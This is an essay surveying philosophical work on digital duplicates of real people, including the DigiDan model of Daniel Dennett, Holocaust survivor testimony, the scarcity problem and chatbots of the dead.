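Danaher and Nyholm's clearest example of a permissible duplicate is DigiDan, a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Its makers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 articles, as Schwitzgebel (2025) reports in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*. For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers per question from the model, without choosing the best ones, and asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's.

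Someone guessing at random would have been right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of what Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

Danaher and Nyholm think DigiDan meets all five conditions. Dennett agreed to the model and its proposed uses, and the experiment had some scientific value. The researchers were open about their work and took precautions against harm, and the research didn't require Dennett himself to be present. Danaher and Nyholm add that a permissible duplicate can still be a bad idea, though they think this one was probably a good idea.

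Yet in May 2023 Dennett called for a ban on making or passing along "counterfeit people", his term for any AI that can pass for a person. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his warning that they are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". In a later post, *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, Danaher suggests that Dennett's experience with DigiDan may have contributed to his unease.

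Dennett could consistently support both the experiment and the ban. The participants knew that most of the answers came from a machine, so nobody was passing DigiDan off as Dennett. Danaher and Nyholm argue that if people can satisfy their principle in practice, this helps to discredit such firm opposition. It does count against the view that all duplicates are wrong in themselves, but Dennett was worried about what would happen if anyone could make convincing fakes. A government that cannot stop careless people from using a technology may have good reason to ban it, even if it is harmless when used with care.

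### Twin, duplicate or simulation

Dennett's model also features in a dispute about whether to call personalised models "twins". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that the word is misleading. It could imply that the model's output closely resembles what the person would say, that the model has access to the person's memories and acts as a single coherent agent in every part of life, or even that it has similar conscious experiences. They think current systems fit none of these three readings.

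As evidence on the first reading, Annoni and colleagues say that experts and blog readers could reliably distinguish DigiDan from Dennett. This overstates the result, since the experts were wrong about half the time. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-3. Their other arguments are better. A model trained on the philosopher Derek Parfit's writings would lack information about where he liked to take photographs, and its answer might be invented. A model also stays as it was when its training ended, so it would miss any later changes in a person's views.

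It can be unclear what a faithful answer would be. Schwitzgebel thinks that on one of the ten questions, DigiDan's answer arguably reflected Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett's own answer did.

"Duplicate" drew similar criticism from some people who heard Danaher and Nyholm present their work. They thought it suggested a complete copy and preferred "simulation". Danaher and Nyholm kept "duplicate" because the makers of these systems intend them to function as equivalent to the original in at least some contexts. Schwitzgebel was more cautious about his own model, telling Vice, "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett." Another rival term is "AI SIM", short for AI simulation of an individual mind. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) proposes a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication.

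The choice of word affects transparency. A family may know they are talking to a machine and still trust it too much because a company calls it their father's "twin".

### What follows if a condition fails

Danaher and Nyholm claim that the five conditions are sufficient together, not that each is necessary, so the principle does not settle whether a duplicate that fails one of them is wrong. For example, a chatbot of Jonathan Swift cannot meet the consent condition, but Danaher and Nyholm would allow one because he died long ago, an exception that does not follow from the principle.

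In their conclusion, however, Danaher and Nyholm say that people can also use the principle as a scale, on which a duplicate becomes less permissible the further it falls short of the conditions. This does not follow from the conditions being sufficient either. A British passport is enough to let someone live in Britain, but someone with a visa instead may have just as much right to live there. To justify the scale, Danaher and Nyholm also need to show that failing a condition counts against a duplicate. Their reasons for requiring consent and transparency largely show this, but how much a failure matters will depend on the case.

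Two of the conditions contain a moral judgement. If a situation morally requires the original to be there, it is normally wrong to send a duplicate. If the precautions are less than appropriate, someone has taken too little care. Failing either condition therefore comes close to making the duplicate wrong, whereas failing to get Swift's consent does not.

The principle is hard to apply largely because Danaher and Nyholm deliberately left the word "appropriate" vague. They suggest using risk matrices, which rank dangers by probability and severity, but these don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Two people could both accept the principle and still disagree about whether a university should let duplicates teach its courses, because they disagree about whether the safeguards are appropriate. The vagueness makes the principle easier to accept but less useful for settling disputes. Consent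 and transparency are more definite, and anyone who makes a duplicate without them needs some other justification.

### Testimony from Holocaust survivors

Kozlovski and Makhortykh apply the principle to a much harder case than DigiDan. In the Shoah Foundation's *Dimensions in Testimony*, people can already ask questions of recordings of Holocaust survivors, and software finds the survivor's closest recorded answer. Kozlovski and Makhortykh imagine a version in which generative AI composes new answers and delivers them with the survivor's face and a synthetic copy of their voice.

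They think such a duplicate would easily do some good, and that visitors to a museum would probably know what it was. But visitors should be able to tell the survivor's own testimony from what the AI has added. The duplicate could open with a disclaimer and say "I" only when it quotes the survivor directly.

Consent is more difficult. Many survivors are elderly and may struggle to understand the technology, and nobody can tell them in advance everything the duplicate might say. If a survivor has died, it is unclear whether an archive or the family may decide.

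Eva Kor's case illustrates the risks. She survived Josef Mengele's experiments at Auschwitz and later publicly forgave the Nazis, which other survivors found controversial. She recorded an interview for the project in 2016 and died in 2019. A generative duplicate might play down her forgiveness or reduce her to it. If asked about the genocide in Rwanda, it might extend her forgiveness to people she would not have forgiven. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest restricting the topics, auditing the answers and having trained educators monitor conversations. They admit that several of these safeguards could make the experience less immersive, which would remove part of the reason for using generative AI.

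Kozlovski and Makhortykh say the question of authentic presence is becoming theoretical, because soon there will be no survivors left to speak. This seems hasty, because the recordings will still exist, and if only a witness can give testimony, a sentence Kor never said is not testimony, even when no witnesses are alive. The case for a duplicate that repeats her words is much stronger than the case for one that adds to them.

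They reach no final verdict, and say that much depends on how people put the safeguards into practice.

### Legal rights and proportionality

Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise the problem of how anyone could enforce a withdrawal of consent once a duplicate is in use. A moral principle alone cannot enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes combining the five conditions with enforceable legal rights and robust systems for handling the data. Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick, in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, find that existing law offers only partial guidance, spread across fields such as data protection, contract and personality rights. Better laws could force a company to delete a duplicate, but they would be less effective against copies that strangers had already shared anonymously.

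Nyholm has since co-authored a proposal that gives risk a more central place, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026). Its 23 authors include Kozlovski, Schwitzgebel, Porsdam Mann and Earp, but not Danaher. The paper grew out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025, according to its preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes*. Hurshman and colleagues base their two-tier framework on harm and proportionality, and support it with four values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each concern can vary between fields such as medicine, education and entertainment.

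Both proposals include transparency, and authenticity resembles the condition about real presence. Information permission plays a similar role to consent, but it is a value whose weight can vary. That could make it easier to justify a duplicate of someone who died recently and was never asked. The 2024 principle has no separate condition for appropriate access, although mitigation could include limits on who can use a duplicate.

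The largest change is in how benefits are weighed against harms. Danaher and Nyholm require only minimal value and leave most of the weighing to "appropriate" mitigation, whereas Hurshman and colleagues make proportionality part of the foundation. This makes it clearer where the hard judgements lie, but loses some of the reassurance of sufficient conditions. Someone who meets all five of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions knows that their duplicate is permissible. Under the newer framework, they would still have to show that its benefits justify its risks, which might be true in a theatre but not in a hospital.

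## Scarcity and the value of the duplicated person

A duplicate can meet all five conditions and still seem to cost the original something. People value a friend or a favourite teacher partly because there is only one of them, with only so much time to give. Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, ask whether copying people takes some of that value away. The argument that it does is short:

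1. Being scarce adds to the value of a person's life, or of parts of it.
2. Digital duplicates make a person less scarce.
3. Digital duplicates may therefore make a person's life less valuable.

The first premise, that people are valuable partly because they are scarce, is a common view among ethicists. An evening with a friend means something partly because the friend has a limited number of evenings and could have spent this one elsewhere. The second premise, that digital duplicates make people less scarce, seems obvious once an AI copy can answer the friend's messages.

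Danaher and Nyholm make five main points about this argument:

- It is plausible at first sight, so the threat deserves an answer.
- The role of scarcity is disputable, because scarcity can also seem a tragedy that limits a person's value.
- There are two kinds of scarcity, instrumental and intrinsic, and they contribute to value in different ways.
- Duplicates may reduce instrumental scarcity to some extent, but the effect of this on value varies greatly.
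- Duplicates do not affect intrinsic scarcity and may even heighten it.

### Instrumental and intrinsic scarcity

People are instrumentally scarce because they cannot serve many ends at once or serve any end forever. A surgeon cannot operate in two hospitals at the same time, and will eventually retire. People are also intrinsically scarce, because each person is unique, whatever ends they serve. Danaher and Nyholm illustrate this by imagining that you have an identical conjoined twin with a separate brain. The twin would share many of your experiences but would still be someone else, and could not replace you if you died.

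A duplicate can reduce instrumental scarcity because it can answer questions in several places at once and continue after the original person's death. It does not reduce intrinsic scarcity because it copies neither the person's identity nor their experiences. A chatbot trained on someone's emails is certainly not that person, since even a twin is someone else.

This distinction badly weakens the original argument, which works only if both premises are about the same kind of scarcity. The second premise is false if they are about intrinsic scarcity, and the first is doubtful if they are about instrumental scarcity, because a surgeon isn't more valuable just because she can't help the patients in the other hospital. The evening with a friend is a better example for the argument, since spending limited time on someone shows that you care about them. But a duplicate doesn't give the friend any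 more evenings, so an evening in person still takes up as much of the friend's limited time and means as much as before.

It is harder to see how duplicates could heighten intrinsic scarcity, since nobody can become more unique. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) put the idea better in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*. If copies of someone are everywhere, time with the real person, whose conscious attention is limited, may seem more special by contrast.

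Voinea and colleagues also doubt that "intrinsic scarcity" has a single meaning. Danaher and Nyholm sometimes seem to mean that a person is one of a kind, and sometimes that a person has their own subjective point of view. Voinea and colleagues argue that living longer would make someone less intrinsically scarce only in the second sense. The ambiguity matters less for today's duplicates, because a chatbot that has no experiences doesn't create a second you or add to your experience.

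### A teacher with a thousand duplicates

Suppose a chemistry teacher has ten hours a week for individual tutoring. With her agreement, the school makes a digital duplicate of her from her lessons and marked homework and runs a thousand copies of it.

A digital duplicate can make a teacher's explanations available to every student, even at midnight before an exam, along with her favourite examples, her jokes and the order in which she introduces ideas. The duplicate can remain available after she dies. Voinea and colleagues imagine a duplicate of Marie Curie teaching radioactivity and one of Richard Feynman teaching quantum physics to students worldwide.

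The teacher still has only as much attention as she had before she was duplicated. She doesn't know what a student asked her duplicate last night unless she reads a record of it, and she wasn't there to be pleased when he finally understood. Even a thousand duplicates would not give the school another adult to notice that he has stopped eating lunch.

Many of the copies also add little. If no more than 200 students ever want help at the same time, 800 copies stand idle. Extra hours also help each student less, since the tenth hour may be spent repeating what was cleared up in the first. And if every school has a duplicate of a good chemistry teacher, this teacher's duplicate adds only what is distinctive about her. Voinea and colleagues compare the effect to "flooding the market".

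However, copies can bring diminishing returns without any loss of value. The 201st copy does no good, but it takes nothing away from the good that the first 200 do. The teacher loses something only if people treat her differently because of the copies, for example if the school cuts her hours or her students stop listening in class. These changes would harm her, but they would not make her life less valuable.

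Sweeney, in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, denies that duplicates make anyone less scarce, even instrumentally. Something becomes less scarce only when there is more of it, and we do not regard an avatar as the person it represents, so its actions are not that person's actions. On this view, the teacher still tutors for only ten hours a week, even if a thousand avatars tutor in her style.

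Nyholm's remarks about academic clones support the same conclusion. If researchers cannot take credit for what a personalised model writes, the teacher can hardly claim her duplicate's thousand tutorials as her achievement. But people can be useful at a distance, and in ways that are not their achievements. A teacher who writes a good textbook helps students she never meets. Duplicates can reduce instrumental scarcity in this modest sense. Sweeney also thinks avatars can undermine the value of human uniqueness without making anyone less scarce, so rejecting the second premise does not remove every worry about copying.

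### Relationships and groups

The teacher's students may want more from her than chemistry lessons. Voinea and colleagues introduce the idea of relational scarcity, the limits on how many meaningful relationships a person can sustain and how deep they can be. Relationships take time, thought and emotional energy, which are all limited.

Duplicates could ease the limit on how many people someone can interact with. An influencer's duplicate could give followers advice and conversation when the influencer has no time for them, and could also earn the influencer money. Voinea and colleagues think duplicates cannot directly deepen a relationship, because its intrinsic value depends on both people experiencing it. In their example, if you send your duplicate to talk to your close friend Eve, she is not talking to you, and you may never find out what they discussed. But a duplicate could help indirectly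 by taking over routine conversations, which would leave you more time for Eve.

The claim about numbers depends on what counts as a relationship. It may be more accurate to say that the followers now need less from the influencer. Voinea and colleagues allow for this, saying that duplicates might meet only some of the needs that relationships normally do. The indirect benefit depends on what people do with the time they save. The teacher could spend it with students who are struggling, but the school could also give her another class.

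The philosopher Benjamin Lange, a colleague of Nyholm's in Munich, applies the idea to groups. *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity* (Lange 2025) defines collective scarcity as the constraints groups face in sustaining their size, cohesion and function. It too has an instrumental form, such as a shortage of people to fill a group's roles, and an intrinsic form, which consists of limits on the group's cohesion, shared identity and trust. Lange distinguishes organised groups, such as committees and sports teams, from groups whose members share a feature, such as cultural communities.

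An organised group, such as a board missing several members, could use duplicates of those members to keep making decisions. But an online gaming team made up of duplicates might play well without the camaraderie that made playing together worthwhile. A cultural community could use duplicates to spread its traditions more widely, at the risk of misrepresenting them or weakening the ties between its members. Lange concludes that making individuals less scarce does not automatically help their group and may harm it.

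If every teacher in the chemistry department sent a duplicate to staff meetings, each would save an hour, but the department would lose the occasions on which its members get to know and trust one another. "Scarcity" may not be a good name for this loss. A department can have plenty of members and meetings but no trust, and duplicates could not supply what is missing. The board example raises a further difficulty. Boards usually require a minimum number of members so that enough people consider a decision and answer for it, and duplicates could fill the seats without doing either.

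### Is there a scarcity problem?

Voinea et al. and Lange build on Danaher and Nyholm's framework, but Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, rejects its starting point. He concludes that there is no support for the thesis that duplicates, even partial ones, make the real person prima facie less valuable by making them less scarce. He adds that if the thesis were true, it would be among the most important insights in the ethics of technology, because duplication is so simple.

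The thesis is more plausible as a claim about how much other people prize someone's time and company than as a claim about moral worth, since people often do care less about what they can easily get. Duplicating someone is easy, so if the thesis were about moral worth, anyone could lower a stranger's worth by training a chatbot on their public posts, and a lifeboat crew would have slightly less reason to rescue a singer whom many people had copied. Hardly anyone would accept that. Danaher and Nyholm themselves call the threat disputable, so they and Lundgren disagree mainly about whether the argument has any force at all.

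Nyholm replied to Lundgren and to Voinea and colleagues in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (November 2024). He describes the original question as how duplication "might be seen as affecting" the value of people, both as unique individuals and as scarce resources. The question in this form partly survives Lundgren's objection, because people could come to see someone as less valuable even if they were wrong. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the person really is less valuable. The wording also leaves open what makes a person intrinsically scarce and whether friendship needs its own category. A friend is a unique individual and sometimes a scarce resource, but neither description covers the history two friends share.

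### Chatbots of the dead

That shared history matters most when one of the two people has died. Dennett did not want DigiDan to outlive him. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) report that he and its makers had agreed on this, and that they deleted it after his death. Some companies instead offer the bereaved duplicates that outlive the person. One of them, YOV (short for "You, Only Virtual"), promises customers that "you never have to say goodbye".

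Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025), in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, reject such promises. They use the word "thanabot" for an LLM-based chatbot that imitates someone who has died. They argue that a relationship with a thanabot cannot continue the relationship with the dead person, and that it is less good in itself than a healthy, close relationship with a human being. Their argument for the first claim is:

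1. A relationship with a thanabot continues the relationship with the dead person only if the thanabot and that person are the same individual.
2. They are not the same individual.
3. The relationship with the thanabot is therefore not a continuation.

Campbell and colleagues support the first premise with the film *Swan Song*, in which a dying man, Cameron, can have a clone with all his memories secretly take his place. They change the story so that Cameron is later cured and lives on elsewhere, which makes it hard to claim that the clone is Cameron. His wife, Poppy, doesn't notice the replacement, but she is now in a new relationship with a different person. In another of their cases, a mother brings home one of her newborn identical twins, believing that the other has died, and a week later someone secretly swaps the two. She wrongly thinks that her relationship with the first baby has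 continued.

To support the second premise, Campbell and colleagues point out that people often make a thanabot before the person it imitates dies, and one person cannot be two individuals at once. It would also be mysterious if an unchanged program turned into the person at the moment of death. The program does not continue the person's body, and they see little reason to think that an LLM has the beliefs, memories and desires that would continue the person's mind.

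Karpus and Strasser draw on Derek Parfit's work to offer a less all-or-nothing picture. A faulty teleporter might rebuild some passengers with a new favourite ice cream and others with an entirely different personality, but there is no exact point between these extremes at which a passenger becomes someone else. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. Karpus and Strasser suggest that a replica could extend someone's personhood without being identical to them. A relationship with the replica might then partly continue the relationship with the original person.

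This applies to a thanabot only if it has psychological states and doesn't just produce text that resembles them. Campbell and colleagues deny that thanabots have such states, partly because LLMs predict words from statistical patterns. That reason has become less convincing as models have grown more capable. But even a model that understood everything it wrote would have only a weak connection to most dead people, because they never wrote down most of what they remembered.

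A widow might accept all this and reply that she never mistook the chatbot for her husband. She misses talking with him, and talking with the chatbot may be just as good. Campbell and colleagues raise this objection, and their example strengthens it. Cameron's clone could love Poppy as much as Cameron did, so a new relationship with a different individual could be as good as the old one. The argument about identity therefore can't show that a thanabot is a poor substitute.

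Campbell and colleagues argue that a thanabot lacks most of what makes close relationships good, such as mutual understanding, affection, trust and a free commitment to each other. It has no life of its own to share, so a message that it spent the afternoon baking blueberry muffins would be false. It cannot leave, and its user may be able to delete it. They compare it to Jay, an imaginary man who behaves like a devoted friend but has no experiences, as his friend May knows. Campbell and colleagues think that May's friendship with Jay is worse in itself than a good friendship with an ordinary person, and that the same is true of a relationship with a thanabot.

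Someone could reply that only behaviour matters in judging a relationship. Danaher has defended a similar view about the moral status of robots. Campbell and colleagues reject the reply but offer little against it beyond the case of Jay. That case does not isolate Jay's lack of feelings, because he also makes up stories about his day, always puts May first and cannot end the friendship. An honest Jay who was free to leave would be a better friend, though many people would still prefer a friend who has feelings.

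Because her husband is dead, the widow has to choose between having the thanabot and not having it, so the comparison with a healthy human relationship also doesn't quite fit her case. Campbell and colleagues accept that talking to a thanabot might comfort her and support her continuing bond with her husband, as visiting his grave might. They also describe a woman whose chatbot of her dead lover told her that he was "in hell". They think that the balance of benefits and harms will differ from one user to another and that empirical research is needed to determine it. There is also a risk that the company running the thanabot will go bankrupt, in which case the widow may have to grieve a second time.
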